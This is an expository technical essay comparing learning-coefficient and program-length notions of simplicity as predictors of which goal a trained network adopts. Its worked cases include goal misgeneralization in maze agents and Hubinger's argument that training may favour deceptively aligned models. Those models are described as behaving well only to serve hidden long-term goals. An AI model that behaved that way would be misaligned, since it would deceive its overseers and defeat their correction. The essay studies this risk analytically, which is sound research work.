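# Experiments that could separate learning-coefficient from description-length predictions about which goal a neural network learns

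## Two meanings of "simple" and the question of which goal is learned

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs score well on the training data. Many different settings of the weights usually score equally well, but they can produce quite different behaviour on inputs that weren't in the training data. To predict which setting training will reach, researchers often assume that it favours the simplest solution that fits the data. Some AI safety researchers use the same idea to predict what goals a trained system will pursue.

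"Simplest" has two precise meanings in this literature. In algorithmic information theory, the simplest rule is the one that the shortest program can compute. In singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, the simplest solution is the one whose weights can vary most without worsening the fit. An argument about which goal a network learns may hold under one meaning but fail under the other.

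### The cheese and the corner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does, and the reward can leave the agent's goal open. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The software generated a fresh maze each time but always put the cheese in the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" therefore earned the same reward in every maze the agent met, and more training on such mazes could not have separated them. When the researchers moved the cheese to random spots, the agent still found its way through the maze, ignored the cheese and went to the corner. (Later work rebuilt this design in a small gridworld.)

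The corner is a proxy goal, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike training. An agent that blunders into walls in a new maze has failed in a different way, because it isn't acting competently. Langosco and colleagues formalise this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through the new environment. In the first, the agent is optimising some reward function, with a prior over the possible reward functions. In the second, it is running some unoptimised policy, with a prior over policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation.

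For this to happen, training has to be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy has to match the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. When both conditions hold, as they often do, the goal the agent learns depends on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of the network and the training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues expected these biases to favour proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or yield reward more often.

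In another of their mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Over 102 trials, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The only ground for calling colour a simpler cue than shape is that the agent chose it, since the experiment did not separately measure how simple either rule was. Designers who already know the proxy don't need such a measure, because they can add training data that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. In CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels had the coin at the right-hand end, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the learned goal. The problem is harder when nobody has thought of the proxy.

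### The simplicity argument about goals

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out an argument for that harder case. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other, long-term goal. It looks the same as a well-meaning system throughout training, so Hubinger turns to inductive biases, though he concedes that the field understands them poorly.

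The argument assumes what Hubinger calls low path dependence, meaning that training ends at the simplest algorithm that fits, whatever route it takes. A separate part of the talk covers the opposite case, where the outcome depends on the order in which a network acquires its abilities. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement, and treats the network as a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. Any network that does well on a hard task needs roughly the same world model and optimisation procedure, so comparing total length reduces to comparing the lengths of the objectives.

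A network that holds the intended goal must encode that goal, and a network that defers to an outside statement of the goal must encode exactly where to look. A deceptive network can have any long-term goal, including whichever is shortest to encode. Hubinger's examples are paperclips, stamps and gold coins. Only the honest networks get longer as the intended goal grows more complicated, so at some level of complexity the deceptive network becomes the simplest. However, Hubinger notes that a bias towards fast algorithms would count against the deceptive network, because it must work out each time it runs that good behaviour serves its purposes.

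The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the mouse. Both candidate agents need to know how to get through a maze, but they have different destinations. "Up and to the right" looks like a short instruction, whereas "the cheese" requires some description of how cheese looks on the screen. By this reasoning, the agent should learn to go to the corner, and it did. However, one success explained in hindsight is weak support, and the argument used "short" informally.

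In *Simplicity arguments*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "simple". Hubinger's measure, as Carlsmith reads it, is re-writing simplicity, which measures the length of the program that results from rewriting what a large, messy network does in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity measures roughly how many of the network's own parameters the algorithm occupies. Carlsmith finds parameter simplicity easier to connect with what training selects, because training works on parameters rather than Python code, and an algorithm that needs fewer parameters frees the rest for other useful work. Calling a solution simple can also just mean that it had a high probability to begin with, an empty use of the word called "trivial simplicity". Without further support, the verdict on colour and shape would use "simple" only in this trivial sense.

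Carlsmith also doubts that differences in simplicity between goals are large enough to matter. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up about a million parameters, or a millionth of the whole. A capable deceptive model already needs the concept of honesty to pretend that honesty is its goal, so actually having that goal would only require extra parameters to point to the concept. Pointing to one of 2^50 concepts takes at most 50 bits on average, which at one parameter per bit is one twenty-billionth of the model.

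This objection is weaker for the cheese and the corner. An agent that heads for the corner doesn't need to represent cheese at all, so it saves the whole cheese detector, not just a pointer. The smaller the network and the less it has learned, the more a different goal can change what else it has to compute.

### Program length

Some bias is unavoidable when a learner generalises from data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and the data show that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that agree with these data, with the same number giving each possible value at 0. For example, f(x) = x gives 0 at 0, while x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with remainders taken modulo 19, fits the same three points and gives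 9. The data do not favour f(x) = x over the other functions that fit, so a learner that prefers it must have had that bias already.

One way to define the leaning exactly is as a preference for short programs. The program length of a rule, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines it relative to a fixed general-purpose language, and suggests Fortran, Java or LISP as equally good choices. No algorithm computes K for every input, so experimenters use stand-ins, such as the length of a compressor's output or of a formula in a small invented language.

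Giving each rule a prior weight of 2^(−K) turns lengths into probabilities, provided the weights have a finite sum. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves Kraft's inequality, which guarantees that they do. The inequality applies when no program is the beginning of another, so that a machine can tell where each one ends. Each program can be read as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. A program of length l then covers an interval of width 2^(−l), and no two intervals overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which fill the range from 0 to 1 exactly. The weights 2^(−K) are often called the universal prior. Ray Solomonoff's original version adds up 2^(−length) over all programs that produce the same output, which changes the weight only by a bounded factor.

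Solomonoff induction applies Bayes' rule to this prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the likelihood as 0 or 1: a rule that contradicts the data drops out, and a rule that fits keeps its weight. It follows that two rules which both fit keep the odds they started with, however long training goes on. For the mouse those odds are

P(corner) / P(cheese) = 2^(K(cheese) − K(corner)).

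If the corner goal is ten bits shorter, the odds in its favour are 1,024 to 1 after a hundred mazes and remain the same after a million.

K depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Bédard writes the theorem as C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + b_T, where U is a universal machine, T is any other machine, and C is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Unlike K, C doesn't require programs to mark their own end. A program written for T can run on U with an interpreter for T placed in front of it. The interpreter's length, b_T, is the same for every x, so the shortest program for x on U is at most b_T bits longer than the shortest on T. For example, given a LISP interpreter written in Python, the shortest Python program for an object exceeds the shortest LISP program by at most the length of that interpreter.

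The constant hardly matters for long and complicated objects, but it can decide a comparison of two goals. If two languages can disagree by up to b bits on the description length of any one goal, they can disagree by up to 2b bits on the difference between two goals, and an interpreter for a whole language may well be longer than the description of either goal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives an example in which a row of zeros is simpler than a row of zeros followed by ones on a "natural" universal machine, but the order is reversed on a "gruesome" machine. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about the argument for deceptive goals, noting that people often dismiss the constant and that it is unclear when this is justified.

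*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the standard reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. This doesn't help much with proxy goals, because every training maze is consistent with both reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. More training mazes therefore don't change the odds between the two goals, and if two machines assign different odds at the start, the difference remains.

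The treatise also suggests giving the machine existing knowledge before asking it to predict anything. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly propose measuring length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. They grant that any prior can be described as a bias towards simplicity in some language, and they point to preliminary evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate this kind of induction. Applied to goals, the proposal matches Carlsmith's point about pointers, that only the bits a goal adds to what the network already represents should count. An experimenter who tests program length has to fix both the language and the background knowledge before looking at the outcome, because some choice of the two will fit any result.

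### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory begins with the weights. Write L(w) for the loss of a network with weights w, averaged over the distribution that the training examples come from, and let w₀ be a setting where L has a local minimum. Now allow a small tolerance ε and ask how large a region around w₀ keeps the loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region shrinks, and the speed at which it does so measures degeneracy, the freedom to change weights near a solution with little or no rise in loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt Watanabe's result to the neighbourhood of one solution: for small ε,

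vol(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient (LLC) to stress that it belongs to one particular solution. The constant c and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, have less influence. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution, because the region of good weights shrinks more slowly.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss near the minimum is w², the loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the w⁴ interval is 10 times as long as the w² interval (0.2 compared with 0.02). At ε = 0.00000001, it is 100 times as long (0.02 compared with 0.0002). The cases below use the same method, with each weight that has no natural limit ranging from −1 to 1.

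| Loss near the minimum | Size of the region with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| a sum of d squares | a constant times ε^(d/2) | d/2 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2, with m = 2 |

Near its minimum, a regular model looks like a sum of d squares. Every change of its parameters changes its predictions, and λ is half the number of parameters. An unused parameter doesn't add to λ, because it widens the region by the same factor at every tolerance and so doesn't change the exponent. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explained this count in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. With ten weights, a minimum that looks like a sum of ten squares has a coefficient of 10/2, and one that looks like a sum of eight squares has a coefficient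 of 8/2.

This count fails for neural networks because they are singular. The loss can be flat to higher order in some directions, as with w⁴. It can also be flat along several directions that cross, as with w₁²w₂², where either weight can vary freely while the other is zero. The weights with zero loss then form a cross, and the extra volume near its centre produces the logarithm in the last row of the table.

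λ can be interpreted in bits, which makes it easy to confuse with program length, K. Picking out the low-loss region from a surrounding ball takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so each halving of the tolerance ε adds another λ bits. These bits specify the weights to the precision needed for that tolerance, whereas the bits in K specify the rule in a language unrelated to the network.

The two quantities also describe different things, since K is defined for a rule and a language, while λ is defined for a point in the weight space of one architecture. λ also depends on the data distribution, because the data determine which changes to the weights raise the loss. A goal therefore has no λ of its own, and networks that pursue the same goal can have different values of λ. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show something similar for Turing machines, where two algorithms that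 compute the same function can have different geometry. Calling the corner goal "simpler" in this sense means that some weight settings that send the mouse to the corner are more degenerate than any that send it to the cheese, on the mazes used in training.

### Why degenerate solutions gain weight

The link from geometry to learning runs through Bayes' rule. Start with a prior φ(w) over weights and update on n examples. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. If Lₙ is the average loss on those examples, measured as minus the log-probability of the right answer, then the unnormalised posterior weight of a region B is

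Zₙ(B) = ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over B.

The free energy of the region is −log Zₙ(B), so low free energy means high posterior weight. For a region around a minimum w₀, the leading terms are

Fₙ(B) ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n.

A rough argument explains the terms n Lₙ(w₀) and λ log n. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute exponentially little to the integral, while weights within about 1/n of the minimum count almost fully. The integral is therefore close to exp(−n Lₙ(w₀)) times the volume of the region at tolerance ε = 1/n, which is about c n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of this product gives n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n, plus a constant and a correction that grows no faster than log log n.

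As the number of examples grows, the posterior concentrates on weights that fit more closely, so the acceptable region around every solution shrinks. It shrinks more slowly around a degenerate solution. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ therefore holds a growing share of the remaining region. For coefficients of 4 and 5, the odds in favour of the lower one grow in proportion to n, so a hundred times as much data makes them a hundred times as large. Under the universal prior, by contrast, the odds between two perfectly fitting rules do not change as data is added.

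When the losses differ, the two terms can favor different solutions. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one that fits slightly better. The simple solution has more posterior weight as long as n / log n is below the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. The number of training examples at which the preference switches is the crossover sample size. If the gap in λ is 1 and the gap in loss is 0.01, the switch happens at n / log n = 100, which is about 650 examples. A proxy goal that is slightly wrong in training can therefore remain preferred until the training set reaches the crossover size, even though it fits the data less well.

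Langosco and colleagues saw roughly this behaviour when they placed the cheese anywhere within a region at the upper right of the maze. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. However, they did not measure learning coefficients, and their agents did not learn by Bayesian updating.

The difference between the posterior and actual training affects the whole approach. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps on batches of examples, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the weights that the posterior favours. They still regard singular learning theory as a useful guide, because some training runs have passed through solutions in the order expected from the free energy. Reinforcement learning fits the theory less well, because the formula assumes examples drawn independently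 from a fixed distribution, while the mouse's movements affect what it sees next.

### Measuring degeneracy in a trained network

Nobody can compute the low-loss volume of a large network directly. Lau and colleagues estimate λ with

λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) ), with β = 1 / log n.

Here w₀ is the trained network's weights, and the average E runs over random weights near them. The sampling favours weights with low loss, though the factor β weakens this preference, and a penalty on distance keeps the samples close to w₀. λ̂ therefore depends on how much the loss rises on average when the trained weights are perturbed. If the loss hardly rises, the solution is degenerate and λ̂ is small.

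The simple cases show why the result should equal λ. If the loss is w² and w is drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²), the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. In practice, the samples come from a noisy version of gradient descent, and their quality depends on settings the experimenter must choose.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known from theory, and found it accurate. They then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy, so ordinary training choices affect how degenerate a solution SGD finds. However, the more degenerate solutions in that experiment were also the better ones,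 and it included no pair of goals that the two meanings of "simple" could rank differently.

### The open question

In the interview with Filan, Murfet applied this point to arguments like Hubinger's, saying that nobody has established that SGD is biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and that it is "simply wrong" to think of the posterior's preference as roughly description length. Murfet allowed that the learning coefficient does behave like a count of the variables one has to specify when the loss is locally a sum of squares. In other cases, a low coefficient can reflect other properties, such as a program's ability to work when the machine misreads part of its code. Murfet added that the worry about deceptive goals may still be justified, and did not claim to know what SGD itself favours.

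Both sides of the dispute thus rely on an unproved assumption about SGD. Hubinger assumes that it behaves like a search for short code, and singular learning theory applies to trained networks only so far as SGD resembles Bayesian updating. If short code and degenerate weights always went together, whichever of the mouse's two goals had the shorter program would also have the more degenerate weights, and the difference would matter mainly to theorists. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketched an early connection between the length of a Turing machine and its learning coefficient, so it is reasonable to think that short code and degenerate weights often go together. But the definitions do not guarantee this, and an argument based on one measure does not apply to a network whose training follows the other. Do the two measures ever favor different goals, and has anyone checked which one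 training follows when they do?

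## What the theorems say about when the two measures agree

A theorem supports interpreting λ in bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that λ determines, to leading order, how many bits it takes to specify a network well enough to encode data efficiently. Those bits describe the weights rather than the rule, so the theorem does not rule out disagreement between the two measures. Turing machines that make reading errors show how the measures can disagree.

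### A code for weights

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points to a receiver, and both know the architecture of some network. The sender can first name a probability distribution p that the network can express, and then send the data in a code built for p, in which a data point x costs −log p(x). Statisticians call this a two-part code. Naming p costs bits, but a good choice of p makes the data cheaper to send. Urdshals and colleagues ask how much longer the whole message is than one written in the ideal code, which uses the true distribution q and doesn't have to name it. The excess is

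Rₙ = (length of the name of p) + Σ log( q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ) ).

A network can express infinitely many distributions, so the sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of them. Every distribution the network can express must lie within ε of some grid point, where distance is the average extra code length per data point from using the wrong code (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Each grid point's name is −log₂ v bits long, where v is the fraction of the allowed weights whose distributions lie within ε of that point. A grid point with v = 1/1,024 gets a 10-bit name, and one with v equal to one millionth gets a name of about 20 bits.

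A finer grid lets the sender find a closer match to the data but makes every name longer. Urdshals and colleagues shrink ε in proportion to 1/n. The best-fitting distribution comes from only n samples, so it already misses the truth by about 1/n, and a finer grid would use bits on detail that the data cannot support. A grid g times coarser, with g growing as the data accumulate, would waste about g times as many bits on encoding the data but shorten the name only by a multiple of log g.

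With ε proportional to 1/n, the excess cost of the data stays bounded as n grows, and only the name gets longer. The share of weight space within ε is about ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1), by the volume law that defines λ. Taking minus the logarithm gives

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a term that stays bounded with high probability. For a regular model with d parameters, the leading term is (d/2) log n, the classical answer. With a million data points log₂ n is about 20, so the leading term comes to about 100 bits when λ is 5 and about 60 bits when λ is 3.

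The proof assumes that the network can express the true distribution exactly, that no outcome has a probability near zero, and that the data points are independent draws. Urdshals and colleagues call the last assumption a severe weakness for language, although one can treat each long chunk of training text as one independent draw. They add that the framework doesn't yet explain what fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does to a model.

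Another obstacle to applying the theorem to goals is that the code names distributions over the training data. Two networks that choose the same moves in every training maze have the same distribution, so the code would give the same name to a network that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner. Only the local learning coefficient, which measures the volume around one solution, can distinguish them.

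Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument for the local case. Suppose a computer stores each of d weights on a grid with spacing h. Rounding does no harm if the cell around the trained weights, whose volume is proportional to h^d, fits inside the region where the loss has risen by less than ε. Comparing the two volumes gives a requirement of about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

However, a cell can have a smaller volume than the region and still extend outside it. For example, in a model with two weights and loss w₁², w₂ is unused and λ is 1/2. The formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But a square cell has to be as narrow as the strip of good weights, so uniform rounding uses ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for each weight, including the unused one. An ideal code would use no bits for w₂. Practical compression therefore measures λ only indirectly, and its accuracy depends on the method.

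### Rounding the weights of language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. They rounded each checkpoint's weights to a limited number of levels, choosing the range of the levels to keep the loss low, and found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend at about that height, though other thresholds gave similar results. They also estimated each checkpoint's LLC by sampling weights around it.

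Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. Over long stretches of training, a straight line accounted for about 98% of the variation (R² of about 0.98). Urdshals and colleagues dropped all checkpoints after step 90,000 from the fits because training looked unstable there, and in two of the smallest models the rounding method failed at step 90,000 itself. Other points appear in the plots but not in the fitted lines.

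The critical number of levels and the LLC also both rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives curves much like those against the LLC, so anything else that grew smoothly during training would correlate with compressibility too. By the rounding argument, the logarithm of the number of levels should grow linearly with λ, but the fitted straight lines relate the number of levels itself to the LLC. These two relations would be hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

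Another reason for caution is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues list them among the "unrealistic values" that the sampling method gives for large networks. For the largest model, the formula would imply that halving the tolerance adds less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The estimates also depend on a temperature setting, and the value that theory recommends is too unstable to use here. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model, made with the same settings, are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

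Other ways of damaging the weights gave a less tidy picture:

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to keep the loss low | Close to linear over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
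| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Largely as expected |
| Random noise of the same size for every weight | Complicated, probably because the weights change size during training |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Loss curves too rugged to compare |

The experiment supports the view that the LLC and the compressibility of weights measure much the same thing, as the theorem would lead one to expect. Researchers therefore can't test the learning coefficient against description length by compressing a trained network's weights and counting the bits, though that is easy, unlike finding the shortest program for what the network does. The count gives the code length of the weights, which λ governs. A correlation between that length and the LLC would show only that two estimates of one quantity agree. Testing the learning coefficient against a distinct measure requires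 describing the rule in a language that doesn't refer to the network's weights.

### Programs that survive misreading

A program can also be treated as a point in a continuous space, with its own learning coefficient. A Turing machine follows a table that gives a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move for each combination of tape symbol and internal state. A universal machine can run any such table by reading it from a description tape. Murfet and Troiani suppose that the universal machine sometimes misreads this description. Each way of misreading an entry has its own probability, and each reading is drawn independently. These probabilities serve as the weights, and the exact program is the point where they are all zero.

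If the machine misreads an entry with probability w, and one misreading can change the answer, then the probability of a wrong answer grows in proportion to w. The loss grows as the square of that probability, because the model already allows a small chance of error in every label. The loss therefore grows as w², and the entry adds 1/2 to λ. An entry that the program never uses adds nothing to λ.

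So far λ behaves like program length. When every used entry affects the output in its own way, λ is half the number of used entries, and the program that uses fewer entries has the lower coefficient. (Murfet and Troiani give all their machines the same alphabet and the same number of states, so every table has the same size, and a shorter program is one that leaves more of the table unused.)

The two measures separate when a program can recover from errors. If it still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of an entry, a wrong answer takes at least s + 1 misreadings. The probability of a wrong answer then grows no faster than w^(s+1), and the loss no faster than w^(2(s+1)). By the volume law, the entry adds at most 1/(2(s+1)) to λ. This bound is 1/2 if the program tolerates no errors, 1/4 if it tolerates one and 1/6 if it tolerates two. For many entries, Murfet and Troiani prove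 that λ is at most d/(2(C+1)) if a program corrects every pattern of up to C errors among d possible misreadings and those are the only errors allowed.

The classic way to get such protection is to repeat a computation and take a majority vote, a method Murfet and Troiani trace to John von Neumann. It works here because each reading is sampled anew, so a misreading in one run need not recur in the next.

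As a toy case, take a program of 100 symbols, each with one possible misreading, and let every symbol affect the output in its own way. Its λ is 100 × 1/2 = 50. Now add a wrapper of 20 symbols that runs the program three times and returns the majority answer. One misreading among the original 100 symbols spoils at most one of the runs, so each of those symbols now costs at most 1/4. Nothing protects the wrapper, and its symbols cost up to 1/2 each. The total is at most

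100 × 1/4 + 20 × 1/2 = 35.

The contributions to the learning coefficient add up because the loss is at most a constant times the sum of 100 fourth powers and 20 squares. The longer program therefore has the lower learning coefficient. A prior based on program length would penalise it by a factor of 2^20, about a million, for its 20 extra symbols, but the posterior over noisy codes shifts towards the longer program as data accumulate.

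A wrapper that corrects one error in a 100-symbol program lowers λ as long as the wrapper has fewer than 50 symbols. A wrapper that corrected any number of errors would remove the original program's contribution to λ, but it would still need fewer than 100 symbols to lower λ overall. Redundancy therefore lowers λ only when the added code is sufficiently shorter than the code it protects.

The toy case assumes that such a wrapper exists. In a real Turing machine, a majority vote needs instructions for keeping the input, resetting the machine, storing the results and comparing them, and the machine can misread any of these instructions. Murfet and Troiani note that voting may help if the correcting mechanism is protected, but that allowing errors in the mechanism is a further problem. In their model, the answer is the state that the machine enters at a fixed final step, and a misreading at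 that step can spoil it directly. Their theorem covers only a chosen set of allowed errors and does not establish anything about λ when every entry can go wrong. So although the exact formula for protected entries is a theorem, the claim that longer, error-correcting programs are favoured overall is unproven.

Murfet and Troiani also work through a small machine with no wrapper, which reads a string of As and Bs and accepts if it finds an A. Its table has 6 rows and allows 30 different misreadings. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of length one or two, and found that 24 of the 30 misreadings never changed the answer when they occurred once. Some of these belong to rows the machine doesn't reach. Others change what the machine writes after it has found an A, which no longer matters because it never leaves the accepting state. With noise restricted to those 24 misreadings, λ is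 at most 24/4 = 6, half the maximum for 24 unprotected entries. When they allowed all 30, the loss curved upwards to second order in only four directions. Much of a program's degeneracy can therefore come from how it is organised, even if nobody built in redundancy.

Like program length, λ depends on the choice of universal machine, but Murfet and Troiani know of no invariance theorem for λ like the one for program length, and say it is unclear what result one could hope to prove. They describe a "cheating" universal machine that recognises part of a program, skips it and looks up the result in a table. Misreadings in the skipped part then no longer affect the output, so the geometry no longer reflects that part's structure. They also warn that smaller terms in the free energy may matter for programs, so λ is only a starting point for explaining what the posterior prefers.

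### Can an architecture make complex functions degenerate?

The disagreement between λ and program length came up for networks in a dispute over whether singular learning theory explains generalisation. Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that it does not. The theory shows that the posterior comes to favour degenerate weights, but degenerate weights need not compute simple functions. The functions they compute depend on the parameter-function map, the rule by which an architecture turns weights into a function, and the general theorems establish little about that map.

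Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1), so 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because there are many ways to change the weights near it without changing the function. Murfet replied in the comments that simpler functions also leave many weights free, and was unsure which had the lower λ.

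The five functions tie on λ. With the single data point, changing the first weight always changes the prediction at x = 1, so every solution has a λ of 1/2. If the data instead cover many values of x and one of the five functions is the truth, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether it has to equal 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. The multiplicity m breaks ties in favour of the higher value. It is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the posterior slightly favours the constant, contrary to Skalse's claim.

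A different model does bear out the general point, and it needs only one weight. Let

f(x) = (1 − a)x⁴ + a + a³(1 − a).

The model is x⁴ when a is 0 and the constant 1 when a is 1. Both functions fit the point (1, 1) exactly. At x = 1 the squared error is a⁶(1 − a)², which behaves like a⁶ near a = 0 and like (1 − a)² near a = 1. So λ is 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant, and repeated observations of the same point would push the posterior towards x⁴. The model is contrived, but no theorem about λ excludes it. It has the same structure as the cheese and the corner, and its more degenerate function, x⁴, takes longer to write down than the constant.

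Murfet accepted that such models can exist, since λ measures how much more information it takes to refine weights that are already almost right, within one model. Murfet also separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, which singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about, and Murfet agreed that the theory has no deep answer to this yet. Skalse replied that the lack of an answer to the second question was exactly the criticism.

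Skalse called the polynomial example pathological and expected low λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks. Liam Carroll, whose introduction to the theory Skalse had criticized, also expected a reasonable correlation between λ and Kolmogorov complexity. Other participants suggested reasons for this. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, a network with four has one to spare. The spare neuron can take over any proportion of another neuron's contribution to the output, or it can have no effect on the output while its incoming weights vary freely. A function that needed all four neurons would leave the weights less freedom to vary.

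Something similar happens in a network that fits a curve with straight segments. When two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, so a curve with fewer bends leaves more weights free. The polynomial example is a poor guide to networks because the same rescalings of its weights are available everywhere. These arguments link λ to the number of neurons or bends that a function needs. They apply to program length only when a rule that needs few neurons also has a short program. That is not always true, because a short program can run a loop many times, while a network without loops may need separate weights for each step.

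### Bounds that run in one direction

Skalse's own explanation of generalisation also relies on counting weights. Its first claim is that a random draw of the weights produces a function f with probability of about 2^(−K(f)), and its second is that SGD behaves roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data. If both claims held exactly, training would favour short programs. A participant in the same discussion sketched a simple argument for half of the first claim.

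Let P(f) be the fraction of weight space that computes f. A program can contain a description of the architecture, use it to list the functions that the network can compute along with their fractions, and give each function a codeword of length about log₂(1/P(f)). Kraft's inequality guarantees that there are enough codewords. Adding the codeword for f turns this into a complete program for f, so the shortest program for f can't be much longer:

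K(f) ≤ K(architecture) + log₂(1/P(f)) + a constant.

A function with a long shortest program cannot take up much of weight space unless the architecture is complicated. For example, if a rule needs 1,000 bits and the architecture takes 200 bits to describe, the rule can occupy at most about 2^(−800) of weight space, up to a constant factor.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, however. A rule with a very short program may still occupy a tiny fraction of the weights. The same participant noted that polynomial models satisfy the bound but generalise badly. Neural networks must differ in that many of the simple functions that matter occupy a large share of their weights, which the bound does not show.

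In his argument about deceptive goals, Hubinger infers that training is likely to find a goal if it has a short description. That inference depends on the missing direction, because the inequality shows only that a goal with a large share of the weights has a fairly short description. The architecture's own description length, like the interpreter's length in the invariance theorem, can also outweigh a difference of a few bits between two goals.

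*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) aims to connect the two theories more closely and begins with a case where shortness and degeneracy coincide. Consider all programs of exactly L bits, each equally likely. If a rule has a program of K bits, the remaining L − K bits can take any value without affecting the computation. At least 2^(L−K) of the 2^L programs therefore compute the rule, a share of at least 2^(−K). With L = 100 and K = 30, that is at least 2^70 programs. The universal prior gives more weight to rules with short programs, so it also gives more weight to rules with many implementations. The two coincide here because the unused bits are completely free.

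For a Bayesian learner that uses such programs, the total prediction error is at most K bits more than the unavoidable error from randomness in the labels. Bushnaq proves a parallel bound for a Bayesian learner with neural networks. Pick any network that the architecture can express, and a tolerance ε. The learner's total error over n examples is at most that network's own error, plus nε, plus

C(ε) = log₂( volume of all the allowed weights / volume of the weights that match the chosen network to within ε ).

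C(ε) takes the place of program length. It is the number of bits needed to specify the network to the chosen precision, much like the length of a name in the code of Urdshals and colleagues. The volume used to define λ includes all nearby weights whose loss is low on average over the training distribution, whereas Bushnaq counts only weights whose outputs agree with the chosen network's on every input the learner might meet. Because of this, the bound still holds when the inputs change after training, and it doesn't require an unlimited number of examples.

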